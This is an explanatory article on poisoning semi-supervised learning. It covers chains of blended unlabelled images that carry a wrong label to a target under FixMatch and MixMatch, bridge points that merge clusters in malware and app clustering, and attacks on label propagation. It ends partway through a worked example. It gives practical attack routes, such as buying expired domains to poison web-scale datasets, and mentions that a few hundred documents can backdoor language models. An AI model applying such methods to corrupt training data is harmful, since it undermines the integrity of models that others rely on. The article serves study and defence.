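# Poisoning semi-supervised learning with chains of unlabelled examples

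## Learning from unlabelled images and the threat of poisoned data

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker plants examples where the model's builder will collect them, and the model learns from them during ordinary training. Semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a small labelled set and a large unlabelled set, is open to a distinctive version of this attack because the unlabelled examples often come from places where anyone can publish, and the model supplies the missing labels itself during training. Nicholas Carlini (2021) showed in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* that an attacker can exploit both facts with a chain of unlabelled images that changes in small steps from a picture of one class to a picture of another. The label of the first picture spreads along the chain, and the finished model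 puts the last picture in the wrong class. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the USENIX Security Symposium that year.

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, say 0.90 for dog, 0.06 for cat and a little for everything else. In supervised training, it learns from pictures that people have already labelled with those classes. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in many small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the labels.

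More labelled pictures generally make a better classifier, but labels are expensive. Carlini cites an estimate that ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost several million dollars to assemble. *MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of medicine, where one label can take the time of several experts. Unlabelled pictures are cheap by comparison, and one classifier that Carlini mentions learned from a billion images scraped from Instagram.

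### Training on guessed labels

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of letting a model label its own training data to a 1965 paper by H. Scudder on the error rates of adaptive pattern-recognition machines. According to *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024), Lee (2013) first used the idea in deep learning for computer vision, in *Pseudo-Label*. For each unlabelled picture, Lee's method takes the class to which the model currently gives the highest probability and trains on it as if it were the true label. The training program recomputes this guess, called the pseudo-label, at every update of the weights.

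The network's early guesses are poor, so Lee gave the unlabelled images no weight for the first 100 epochs (passes through the training data), then raised their weight steadily until epoch 600. On MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset, a network trained with 600 labelled examples misclassified 8.57% of the test digits. Adding pseudo-labels for the remaining training images reduced the error to 5.03%. Lee's explanation relies on the cluster assumption, that examples of one class lie close together and the boundary between two classes should run through the sparsely populated region between them. Training on confident guesses pushes the boundary out of the crowded regions.

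When the model guesses an image's label wrongly, the wrong guess becomes a training target, so the model becomes more confident in it and repeats the mistake. Researchers call this confirmation bias, and *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still counts it among the central problems of the field. The usual precaution is to ignore any guess whose predicted probability falls below a set confidence threshold.

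Consistency training is the other ingredient of current methods. It trains the model to give the same answer for differently altered versions of one input, for instance a photograph and its mirror image. No label is necessary for this. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, observe that it gradually carries label information from labelled examples to unlabelled ones, and they explain how with a graph. Every image is a node, and an edge joins two images if an alteration can turn one into the other. Suppose that alterations never change the true class. Images of different classes then lie in separate pieces of the graph, and one labelled image settles the label of its entire piece, because the label passes from neighbour to neighbour. With m labelled examples, the chance of being unable to label a new image is

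$$\sum_i P_i\,(1-P_i)^m$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that a labelled example falls in piece i. Each term is the chance that the new image lies in piece i while none of the m labelled examples does. For ten equally likely pieces and 40 labels the sum comes to about 1.5%.

Consistency training relies on the clusters of images being separate. If someone adds a chain of intermediate unlabelled images between two clusters, a label can spread from one to the other, and nothing in the training prevents it.

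### FixMatch, step by step

FixMatch, by Sohn and colleagues, combines pseudo-labels with consistency training, and the attackers and defenders discussed below have studied it more closely than any other method. For each unlabelled image, the training program first makes a weakly altered copy by flipping the image left to right half of the time and shifting it by up to 12.5% in each direction. The model predicts class probabilities for this copy. If the most likely class has a probability at or above the confidence threshold, which Sohn and colleagues set at 0.95, it becomes the pseudo-label; otherwise the program skips the image in this round. The program then makes a strongly altered copy of the same image, with randomly chosen distortions and a patch blanked out, and trains the model to predict the pseudo-label for that copy too.

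The quantity that training lowers is $\ell_s + \lambda_u \ell_u$, a loss on labelled images plus a weighted loss on unlabelled ones:

$$\ell_s = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\big(p_b,\; p_m(y \mid w(x_b))\big)$$

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b)\ge\tau\big)\; H\big(\hat q_b,\; p_m(y \mid S(u_b))\big)$$

In the first line, B is the number of labelled images in one training step (64 in the standard settings), $x_b$ is one of those images, and $p_b$ is its true label, written as a probability of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The function w alters an image weakly, S alters it strongly, and $p_m(y \mid \cdot)$ is the model's predicted distribution over the classes y. H is the cross-entropy, which for a label of this form is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class.

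In the second line, μ is the number of unlabelled images per labelled image (7, hence 448 per step), and $u_b$ is an unlabelled image. $q_b$ is the model's prediction for a weakly altered copy of $u_b$, and the pseudo-label $\hat q_b$ assigns all of the probability to the top class in $q_b$. The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the top probability reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The factor $\lambda_u$ sets the weight of the unlabelled part, and its standard value is 1.

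Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.97 for the weak copy of a picture, which passes the threshold, but only 0.60 for the strong copy. The picture then adds −ln 0.60, or about 0.51, to the sum, and the next update pushes the strong copy's probability upward. If the weak copy's probability had been 0.90, the picture would have added nothing.

This design has consequences that matter to an attacker. Once a guess passes the threshold, the formula treats it much like a human expert's label, and no term in the formula separates right guesses from wrong ones. Few guesses pass early in training and more pass later, so the set of images with working labels grows outward from the labelled examples. Sohn and colleagues regard this as a built-in curriculum that starts with easy cases, and found that it made Lee's slowly rising weight unnecessary. They also put the labelled images, without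 their labels, into the unlabelled pool.

Researchers compare such methods on a few public image sets. CIFAR-10 holds 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as birds, cats and horses. SVHN holds 604,388 photographs of house-number digits, including extra images that some studies leave out. Experimenters imitate a shortage of labels in these two sets by discarding most of them. STL-10 was made for semi-supervised learning and has 5,000 labelled images of 96 by 96 pixels, plus 100,000 unlabelled images from a slightly different mix of sources. Studies usually use the labelled images in portions of 1,000.

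On CIFAR-10, Sohn and colleagues reached 94.93% accuracy with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40, or four per class. With one label per class, median accuracy was 64.28% for randomly chosen images and 78% for the most typical ones, but accuracy never exceeded 10%, the level of random guessing, when the labelled images were untypical. So a handful of labelled images can affect how tens of thousands of others are labelled, for better or worse. Low thresholds also reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points, from which Sohn and colleagues concluded that the quality of the pseudo-labels matters more than their number.

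MixMatch and UDA, the two other methods that Carlini attacked most thoroughly, guess labels somewhat differently. MixMatch, by Berthelot and colleagues, averages the model's predictions over two altered copies of an image, then sharpens the average by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. They set T = 0.5, which squares the probabilities, so 0.6 and 0.4 become roughly 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling. The result is a soft label that leans towards one class, and MixMatch uses it in training without a confidence threshold. MixMatch also blends pairs of examples and their labels. UDA, by Xie and colleagues, uses weakly and strongly altered copies as FixMatch does, but it keeps a sharpened soft label and ignores images below a confidence threshold of 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (Carlini's description of UDA gives 0.95). When Sohn and colleagues compared the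 methods on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, the error was 49.78% for pseudo-labels alone, 11.05% for MixMatch, 8.82% for UDA and 5.07% for FixMatch.

### What people use now

FixMatch dates from 2020, but its design is still in use. In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues tested an add-on with FixMatch and four of its descendants. FlexMatch sets a separate threshold for each class, FreeMatch adjusts its thresholds during training, and OTMatch and RegMixMatch add terms to the training objective. On STL-10 with 40 labels, the newer methods do better, with an error of 11.53% for RegMixMatch against 18.82% for FixMatch. With 100 labels, all five have errors between 6.01% and 6.65%, and the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

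Jiang and colleagues point out that the images a threshold rejects mostly lie near class boundaries, and their add-on returns a selection of them to training with corrected soft labels. Error fell in all 30 combinations of method and data. But the middle of a poisoning chain also lies near a boundary, so readmitting such images might well make a method easier to poison, or harder if the corrections are good. Their experiments concern accuracy and do not settle this.

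Pretrained models have changed semi-supervised learning more than new thresholds have. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) started from CLIP and DINOv2, two large vision models pretrained on huge image collections. A simple classifier on top of DINOv2, trained with few labels and no unlabelled images, scored 91.7% on CIFAR-10. On six harder tasks, fine-tuning on the labels alone often matched FixMatch, FlexMatch, SoftMatch (which weights guesses by confidence, whereas FixMatch discards those below a threshold) and FineSSL, a method for pretrained models. When labels alone work as well, practitioners can avoid the risk of poisoning by not using unlabelled data. However, Zhang and colleagues did better than the existing methods on most of the tasks by pooling the pseudo-labels of several fine-tuned models and training on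 the result.

Both approaches are in use. *AgentSSL* (2026) lists FixMatch and SoftMatch alongside FineSSL and V-PET, which pools pseudo-labels in this way, and *μMatch* (2026) applies FixMatch and two related methods to electron-microscope images. Guessed labels are also used to train language models. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each unlabelled mathematics question many times, took the most frequent answer as the label, and rewarded the model for agreeing with it. One model's score on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 12.9 to 40.2.

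### Kinds of poisoning, and why review is no easy answer

Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker wants. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. Carlini cites work by Nelson and colleagues, who reduced a spam filter to chance accuracy by altering 1% of its training data. A targeted attack aims to make the model misclassify one particular input without affecting others. A backdoor attack teaches the model to assign any input containing a certain pattern, called the trigger, to the attacker's chosen class. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022) groups the last two as integrity attacks because in both, the model's general accuracy stays high and its owner has no obvious reason for suspicion.

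The chain is a targeted attack. Against a model that learns from labelled data, a targeted attack can simply submit the target picture with a false label, though a false label is easy to spot. Subtler attacks submit only correctly labelled pictures, and the one Carlini uses for comparison had to alter 1% of the labelled set to get a single CIFAR-10 image misclassified. An attacker who can reach only the unlabelled data has no label to falsify, so they have to choose pictures that the model itself will mislabel.

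Carlini argues that having people check every unlabelled picture to catch poisoned ones would defeat the purpose of semi-supervised learning, because anyone who can afford that can afford to have every picture labelled. This argument is strong if checking means full labelling, but weaker if it means a quick glance. Deciding whether a scan shows a disease takes a doctor, but, as Carlini concedes, anyone can throw out a picture that is plainly not a medical scan. Such a check might be affordable, and it would push the attacker to make pictures that look natural.

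According to *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025), an engineer checking a dataset like ImageNet by hand would probably miss images containing a small trigger, but the paper's authors know of no study that has tested this directly.

### The attacker of 2021, and whether such a person could exist

In Carlini's threat model, the attacker picks a target example x* and a wrong label y* for it, and succeeds if the trained model gives x* that label. The attacker may add N examples to the unlabelled set, fewer than 1% of its size, which for CIFAR-10 means fewer than 500 images. They know the type of neural network, the training method and some of the labelled examples. At least one of those examples must belong to the class y*, because the chain has to start from an image that the model will learn to classify correctly. The attacker cannot change any label or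 access the model during training.

Assuming that the attacker knows the method is reasonable, since the code and standard settings of FixMatch are public. It is a stronger assumption that the attacker knows a labelled example, though Carlini suggests that one could come from a data leak or from techniques that recover training examples from a trained model. If the builder takes labelled images from a public collection, the attacker can find one there. Connor and Emanuele assume less, since their attacker does not know the network's architecture.

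An attacker also needs a way to get the poisoned pictures into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten large image collections whose publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, so each user must download the pictures again. Some of the domains on these lists have expired, and anyone can buy one and serve new pictures from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that for 60 dollars a year a buyer could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million captioned images. A thousand dollars would buy control of at least 0.05% of the same set, 0.12% of Conceptual 12M and 0.61% of FaceScrub, a smaller collection of faces. None of these shares comes near the 1% ceiling, but several of the collections reach the 0.1% that Carlini found sufficient in many settings.

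Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains and logged the requests to see whether anybody still downloaded the collections. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of a real attack by searching for domains that had changed both owner and pictures, and found nothing malicious. In the collection they could check most closely, the only such domain belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements.

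The main proposed remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint published with each picture's address so that users can detect any later change to the picture. Six of the ten collections adopted it, but three later collections did not. A hash only guarantees that users receive what the curator saw. The attacker in the 2021 paper can upload poisoned pictures before anyone collects them, so their hashes will still match.

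An upload must also survive data cleaning, and the best recent figures on this are for text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment planted on a random web page would end up in a language model's training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters, so about 0.13% would get through overall. An attacker can make up for such losses by posting in bulk, but they could be a bigger problem for a chain of images because they may leave gaps in it. Images also go through different filters. Xie and colleagues, for example, recommend keeping only the outside images that an existing model classifies most confidently, which might well remove pictures halfway between two classes.

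It is also unclear whether the attacker needs a certain percentage of the dataset or a certain number of examples. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that the number matters more for language models, and that 250 malicious documents are enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If chains of unlabelled images behave the same way, the size of a collection offers little protection. One tenth of a percent is 50 images in CIFAR-10 and about 400,000 in LAION-400M. The largest dataset in Carlini's experiments, SVHN with 604,388 images, is too small to show whether a chain in a web-scale collection would need 50 images or 400,000.

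## 2013 to 2020: bridge points in clustering and labels that spread over graphs

The idea of joining two groups of data with inserted points comes from clustering, which sorts data into groups of similar items without using labels. Security analysts often cluster data that anyone can contribute to. For instance, they cluster malicious programs from public submission services to find families of malware. In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013) credit Dutrisac and Skillicorn with the first attack that merges two clusters by adding points between them, and develop it into a systematic method. These inserted points are called bridge points, and they are the forerunner of the chain.

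### Why one point can merge two clusters

Biggio and colleagues attacked single-linkage clustering because many security tools used it. The algorithm starts with every data point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. It records each merge in a tree, along with the distance between the two clusters. The analyst cuts the tree at a chosen distance and keeps the clusters formed below the cut.

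The distance between two clusters $C_1$ and $C_2$ is that of their closest pair, however far apart their other members are:

$$d(C_1, C_2) = \min_{x \in C_1,\; z \in C_2} \lVert x - z \rVert$$

Suppose a gap of 2 separates two clusters and the analyst cuts the single-linkage tree at 1.2. The clusters stay separate. If an attacker inserts one point in the middle of the gap, the two remaining gaps of 1 are both below the cut, and the algorithm merges the clusters. In general, bridging a gap of length g with the cut at distance h takes ⌈g/h⌉ − 1 evenly spaced points, where the brackets mean rounding up. With a fixed cut, the number of points an attacker needs does not depend on the size of the dataset.

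### Choosing where to put the bridge

The attacker in the 2013 study knows the whole dataset, the algorithm and its settings, and wants to change the grouping of the original points as much as possible. Biggio and colleagues measure the change by

$$d_c = \lVert YY^\top - Y'Y'^\top \rVert_F$$

The table Y has one row per original point and one column per cluster, with a 1 where the point belongs to the cluster and a 0 elsewhere. An entry of $YY^\top$ is therefore 1 if two points share a cluster. Y′ is the same table after the attack. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so it grows with the number of pairs that the attack joined or separated.

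Testing every possible position would take too long. Cutting the tree into k clusters severs k − 1 links, each between a pair of points, and the attacker considers only the k − 1 positions between these pairs. Biggio and colleagues compare three ways of choosing among them:

- Bridge (Best) inserts each candidate in turn, runs the clustering again and keeps the candidate that does the most damage.
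- Bridge (Hard) saves the extra runs by assuming that a candidate will merge the two clusters beside it.
- Bridge (Soft) also saves the extra runs, but uses estimated probabilities of belonging to each cluster in place of ones and zeros. It can therefore choose a wide gap between large clusters that takes several points to cross. Bridge (Best) passes over such gaps because the first point in them has no visible effect.

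After each insertion, the attacker repeats the procedure on the enlarged dataset.

The tests covered 80 artificial points in a banana-shaped pattern, 475 malware samples described by six features of their web traffic, and 990 images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6. In the table, "split" is the largest number of final clusters that the attack spread any one original cluster across, and "merge" is the largest number of original clusters with members in one final cluster. A value of 1 means no damage. The figures are averages over five runs, and the percentages count the inserted points as part of the data.

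| Data | Inserted points | Split, random points | Split, Bridge (Best) | Split, Bridge (Soft) | Merge, Bridge (Soft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 20 (20%) | 1.15 | 2.40 | 3.85 | 1.22 |
| Malware | 25 (5%) | 1.00 | 1.49 | 2.76 | 1.12 |
| Digits | 10 (1%) | 1.00 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 1.02 |

Random points barely affected the clustering of the malware and the digits, because each one lay far from everything else and formed its own cluster. But with the digits, two well-placed bridge images among about a thousand were enough to raise the number of clusters from 3 to 100, the most the experiment allowed.

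Bridges mostly split clusters instead of merging them because of how the cut was chosen. After each insertion, the experiment used the cut that best reproduced the original clusters, which favours the defender because a real analyst would not know them. Once a bridge has joined two clusters at a short distance, only a lower cut can keep them apart, and a lower cut also splits the clusters themselves.

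A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to a chain. The attacker wanted 100 images of the digit 3 to end up in the cluster of 6s, and moved each image a along a straight line towards the nearest 6, d:

$$a' = a + \alpha\,(d - a), \qquad \alpha = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{d_{\max}}{\lVert d - a \rVert}\right)$$

Here $d_{\max}$ is the greatest distance that any image may move. When $d_{\max}$ was between about 3 and 4, the attack succeeded, and some of the altered images served as bridges for the rest. Above 4, the number of clusters went back up and some of the 3s separated again, because the bridging images had moved too far towards the 6s and left a gap behind them. Biggio and colleagues suggested that a cleverer attacker might alter only a few images to form a bridge, but did not test this.

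### Bridges made of working malware

In the 2013 experiments, the attacker could place a point anywhere within the range of the data, which is harder to do with real files. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) tested the attack on Malheur, an open-source tool that runs programs in a closed environment, records their system calls and clusters the programs by behaviour. In the configuration attacked, each feature records whether a program performed a certain kind of action.

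A program either performs an action or does not, so the attacker cannot average two programs. Biggio and colleagues started from one of the two programs beside the gap and added actions from the other until the result was about equally far from both. They only added actions, so the original malicious function stayed intact. Without that function, a collection service might discard the program.

They set the cut on one half of each dataset, then attacked the other half. On 3,131 malware samples collected up to 2009, Bridge (Best) reduced the number of clusters from 40 to 5 when inserted samples made up 2% of the data, and to 1 at 5%. With the cut fixed, the bridges merged clusters, as the simple example above suggests.

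The attack did less well on 657 samples from 2013. It never merged all the clusters, and after a while further points had no effect because they were too far from both neighbours to connect them. Biggio and colleagues suspect that having fewer features left the attacker less room, but this set had 78 features and the other had 85, a small difference to explain so much. The damage was still considerable, with $d_c$ reaching 250. Biggio and colleagues read this as 250 changed pairs, but their formula takes a square root and counts each pair twice, which would make it roughly 31,000 of 54,000 pairs.

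### Density-based clustering and the weakness of the closest pair

DBSCAN is a popular algorithm that clusters points in dense regions. A point is a core point if it has at least MinPts neighbours within a set distance, and core points within that distance of each other join the same cluster. In *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015) merged such clusters by inserting a series of points. They tested the attack on AnDarwin, a tool that clusters Android apps to find plagiarised ones. AnDarwin represents each app as a set of features. The similarity of two apps is the number of features they share divided by the number that occur in either, and AnDarwin links the apps if their similarity is at least a threshold T.

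The number of inserted apps follows from T. Suppose that two apps have equally many features and none in common, and that each step of the series replaces a fraction x of the features of one app with features of the other. Neighbouring apps in the series then have similarity (1 − x)/(1 + x). Setting this equal to T gives the longest step that still makes a link, and the attacker needs

$$\frac{1+T}{1-T} - 1$$

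inserted apps. That is 2 for T = 0.5 and 18 for T = 0.9. The formula holds for MinPts of 2 or 3. A higher MinPts requires a denser series. With MinPts at 5, the square root of T takes the place of T, and the numbers rise to about 5 and 37, plus a few points at either end.

An analyst can therefore make the attack harder by raising T or MinPts, but Crussell and Kegelmeyer point out that the tool will then miss some plagiarised apps. In their tests on 1,394 apps in 273 clusters, a small number of mergers greatly reduced the accuracy of plagiarism detection. To counter this, they trained a classifier to recognise inserted apps by measures of how unusual each app is, then removed the apps it flagged. *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit, Supplementary Material* reports near-perfect recovery in some tests after training on only five simulated mergers. However, the simulated attacks used the same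 rule for choosing clusters to merge as the real ones, and a defender would not normally know that rule.

According to the 2013 paper, the vulnerability came partly from the closest-pair distance, and algorithms that use averages should hold up better. *Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this. Its attack alters existing points instead of adding new ones and saves time by updating the clustering only for the altered points. With 1% of the points altered, it ran 27 times faster than an earlier attack when tested on MNIST digits and 84 times faster on CIFAR-10.

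They then ran several clustering algorithms on the same altered digits and scored how well each result agreed with the clustering before the attack, from 1 for identical to 0 for unrelated. With 1% of the images slightly altered, single linkage scored 0.04 and DBSCAN 0.07. Three other methods scored at least 0.99: complete linkage, which measures the distance between two clusters by their farthest pair of points; average linkage, which uses the mean over all pairs; and Ward's method, which merges the clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. At least on this pair of digits, these three resisted the small attack much better, but their scores fell to 0.69 when 10% of the images were altered more strongly.

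### Labels that spread over a graph

Clusters have no labels, and a bridge between them only changes which points belong together. Label propagation adds the labels. Zhu and Ghahramani (2002), in *Learning from labeled and unlabeled data with label propagation*, proposed the method, and Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, developed the mathematics. As in Xie and colleagues' picture of consistency training, every example is a node in a graph and labels pass from neighbour to neighbour. But the links now have weights, which usually depend on the distance between the examples:

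$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\gamma \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2\right)$$

The weight is 1 for identical examples and close to 0 for distant ones, and γ sets how quickly it falls. Each example i has a score $f_i$ between 0 and 1 for a given class. A labelled example has a score of 1 if it belongs to the class and 0 if it does not. Franci, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers*, describe the procedure as a repetition of two steps. First, every example takes the weighted average of its neighbours' scores:

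$$f_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij} f_j}{\sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}}$$

Then the program resets the labelled examples to their known values of 1 or 0. It repeats both steps until the scores settle, and gives each unlabelled example the class with the highest score.

The final scores also have a direct formula, which Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, use to plan attacks. They are the scores that minimise $\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2$, a penalty for giving similar examples different scores, while the labelled examples keep their labels:

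$$f_u = (D_{uu} - W_{uu})^{-1}\, W_{ul}\, y_l$$

The subscripts u and l stand for unlabelled and labelled examples. W contains the weights, D is a diagonal matrix of each example's total link weight, and $y_l$ contains the known labels.

### How the pull of a chain fades

An attacker could try to exploit label propagation with a chain of unlabelled examples. The chain runs from a source example x′, which has the attacker's label y\* and so a score of 1 for that class, to a target example x\* of another class. The attacker inserts N − 1 examples between the two, which makes N links, each of weight w. Another link, of weight b, ties the target to its true class, where the score is 0.

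Once the scores settle, each inserted example has the average score of its two neighbours. The scores therefore fall in equal steps along the chain, from 1 at the source to some value s at the target, and each step is (1 − s)/N. The target's score is also a weighted average, so the upward pull of the last chain link must equal the downward pull of the true class:

$$w \cdot \frac{1-s}{N} = b\,s \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad s = \frac{w/N}{w/N + b}$$

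With w = 1 and b = 0.1, a chain of 10 links gives the target a score of 0.5, an exact tie between the two classes. A chain of 50 links gives it about 0.17, and the target keeps its true class. The attack succeeds only if the chain has fewer than w/b links. Electrical resistors in series behave the same way, since each added resistor reduces the current. In single-linkage clustering, by contrast, a chain of any length joins its two ends as long as no gap exceeds the cut.

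The fading depends on labels staying soft. A method such as FixMatch turns a confident guess into a full label, so the label does not weaken at each link in this way.

Adding examples to a single chain shortens the gaps, which strengthens each link, but it also adds links, which weakens the chain. Suppose the source and target are a distance d apart, the chain between them has N equal links, and only neighbouring examples affect each other. Each link then has weight exp(−γd²/N²), and the chain pulls hardest when N is about d√(2γ). Adding more examples after that weakens the pull.

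The attacker can make up for the weaker pull of a long chain by laying several chains side by side, because their pulls add up. Five chains of 50 links pull as hard as one chain of 10, but they require 245 inserted examples instead of 9. In a graph where every pair of examples is linked, crowding examples along one line can have a similar effect, because examples that are not next to each other in the chain also pass on some of the label. The calculation ignores links between the chain and genuine examples nearby. Near the target, most of those examples belong to the true class and would weaken the chain. The exact effect of chain length therefore depends on the data.

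### Attacks on the labelled examples

In the first poisoning studies of label propagation, the attacker altered the labelled data. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can change either the labels or the features of labelled examples. In their introductory illustration, reversing the label of one example also reverses the predicted labels of a whole group of unlabelled examples, because the group is close to that example and far from every other labelled one.

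For classification, the attacker has to find the few labels whose reversal causes the most errors. No efficient exact method is known, so Liu and colleagues compared a greedy search, which reverses one label at a time, with a search that adjusts the probability of reversing each label. On images of the digits 1 and 7, reversing three labels reduced accuracy from 98.46% to 50%, the same as random guessing. On a text-classification set with 1,000 labelled examples, reducing accuracy to that level took about 30 reversals. The attacker did not need the true labels of the unlabelled examples, because label propagation's predictions led to almost the same choices.

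To find the most influential labels, Franci and colleagues count, for each labelled example, the unlabelled examples on which it has more direct influence than all the other labelled examples combined. They then reverse the labels with the highest counts. On the same two digits, with 650 labelled images, reversing 5% of the labels raised the error from 1.25% to 16.22%, and reversing 20% raised it to 43.98%. In their comparison, Liu and colleagues' greedy search never raised the error above 3.04% with the same 650 labels, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse after three reversals. The two teams built their graphs with different settings, which may explain the discrepancy, but how many reversals an attacker needs in practice remains uncertain.

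The same counts can guide a defence, in which an expert checks the most influential labels before training. After an attack on 10% of the labels, Franci and colleagues corrected a third as many labels as had been attacked in this way, and the error on the digits fell from 27.05% to 15.80%. Using the same effort to label new images reduced it only to 24.06%.

This defence would not stop a chain. The source example has the right label, so an expert would confirm it. The count also leaves out influence that passes through intermediate examples, which is the only influence a distant source has over the target.

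The attacks change different parts of the direct formula for the scores. Reversing a label changes $y_l$, and moving a labelled example changes its weights in $W_{ul}$. A chain leaves the labelled examples unchanged and adds rows and columns to $W_{uu}$, the weights among unlabelled examples. Neither team inserted unlabelled examples, so their experiments do not test the fading calculation. Liu and colleagues proposed deep semi-supervised models as the next subject for poisoning research.

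## 2021: how a chain of unlabelled images carries a label to the target

Carlini adapted the bridge points of clustering to deep semi-supervised models and named the result interpolation consistency poisoning. The attacker adds N unlabelled pictures, including copies of the source example x′ and the target example x\*, and makes the others by blending these two:

$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^*$$

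The blend weight α runs from 0, which gives the source, to 1, which gives the target. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the source and 100 in the target has a brightness of 175 at α = 0.25. Carlini's general method requires only a smooth path that begins exactly at x′ and ends exactly at x\*, and blending pixels is the simplest way to get one.

The distance between two blends is the difference in their blend weights times the distance between the original pictures:

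$$\lVert x_\beta - x_\alpha \rVert = |\beta-\alpha|\;\lVert x^* - x' \rVert$$

Fifty evenly spaced images therefore divide the distance between a bird and a dog into steps of about 2% each.

### Why a single copy fails

An attacker who uploads only a copy of the target may help the defender. The copy has no label, so its pseudo-label depends on what the model has learned from other pictures. If the target is a fairly ordinary dog, the model will probably guess "dog", and training on that guess makes it more confident in the right answer. In a two-dimensional illustration, Carlini adds one unlabelled point near the boundary between two classes. The model labels it correctly and the boundary hardly moves.

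In the first epochs, the model learns the labelled examples, including x′. Its confidence in the attacker's label y\* then also rises for pictures very close to x′. Carlini gives two reasons for this. First, neural networks usually change their output only a little when the input changes a little. Adversarial examples, in which a tiny, carefully chosen change flips the prediction, are worst-case exceptions. Second, training uses slightly altered copies of every picture, which makes predictions around each picture more uniform. Once the model is confident enough about the first blend, it trains on that blend with the label y\*, and its confidence in y\* rises for the second blend. This repeats along the chain until the label reaches x\*.

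The early steps are easy because the blends still look mostly like the source. At α = 0.2, a good classifier would probably label the blend y\* without any chain. The attack then has to carry the label past the middle, to images that look more and more like the target.

### Full strength at every step

FixMatch's confidence threshold prevents the fading that weakens long chains in label propagation. Suppose that once the model has learned y\* for one chain image, it gives y\* a probability of 0.97 for the next. If 0.97 became the strength of the next label, and so on down the chain, the strength after 50 links would be

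$$0.97^{50} \approx 0.22$$

But 0.97 exceeds FixMatch's threshold of 0.95, so the image gets a full label and the next link starts at full strength. By this calculation, a chain of 500 links works as well as one of 50, although the label takes longer to reach the target. At 0.94, the label would stop there, at least until further training raised the probability enough. Each link passes on either the full label or nothing, as in single-linkage clustering with a fixed cut.

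The size of each training update shows the same difference. With cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for a class is proportional to q − t, where q is the predicted probability and t is the training label. If the model predicts 0.97 and trains on its own soft guess of 0.97, the gradient is zero. If it trains on a full label of 1, q − t is −0.03, and the minus sign means that the update raises the score. For a strongly altered copy with a prediction of 0.60, the full label makes q − t equal to −0.40. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove more generally that a model already minimises the loss on its own soft labels, so training on them need not change it.

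MixMatch has no threshold, but its sharpening step also pushes an uncertain label back towards certainty. With two classes and the standard setting, sharpening squares the odds. If the model learned each sharpened label exactly, a probability of 0.6 for the attacker's label would rise above 0.998 after four rounds. A probability of 0.4 would fall towards 0 just as quickly, so a chain image that starts slightly below 0.5 soon works against the attacker.

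### An example on a line

A one-dimensional example, with no neural network, shows how labels spread. In each round, every unlabelled point within distance 1 of a labelled point takes that point's label. When labels can spread no further, each remaining point takes the label of the nearest labelled point. Class A, the attacker's label, has a labelled point at 0. Class B has a labelled point at 10 and unlabelled points at 9.5 and 10.5. The target is at 8 and truly belongs to B.

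Without a chain, no label spreads to the target, because its nearest neighbour, at 9.5, is 1.5 away. The target therefore takes the nearest label, B. This is the case of the lone copy. To build a chain, the attacker inserts points at each whole number from 1 to 7.

| Round | Full chain | Point at 4 missing | Full chain, plus a genuine point at 8.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 becomes A; 9.5 and 10.5 become B | 1 becomes A; 9.5 and 10.5 become B | 1 becomes A; 9.5 and 10.5 become B |
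| 2 | 2 becomes A | 2 becomes A | 2 becomes A; 8.8 becomes B |
| 3 | 3 becomes A | 3 becomes A | 3 becomes A; **target becomes B** |
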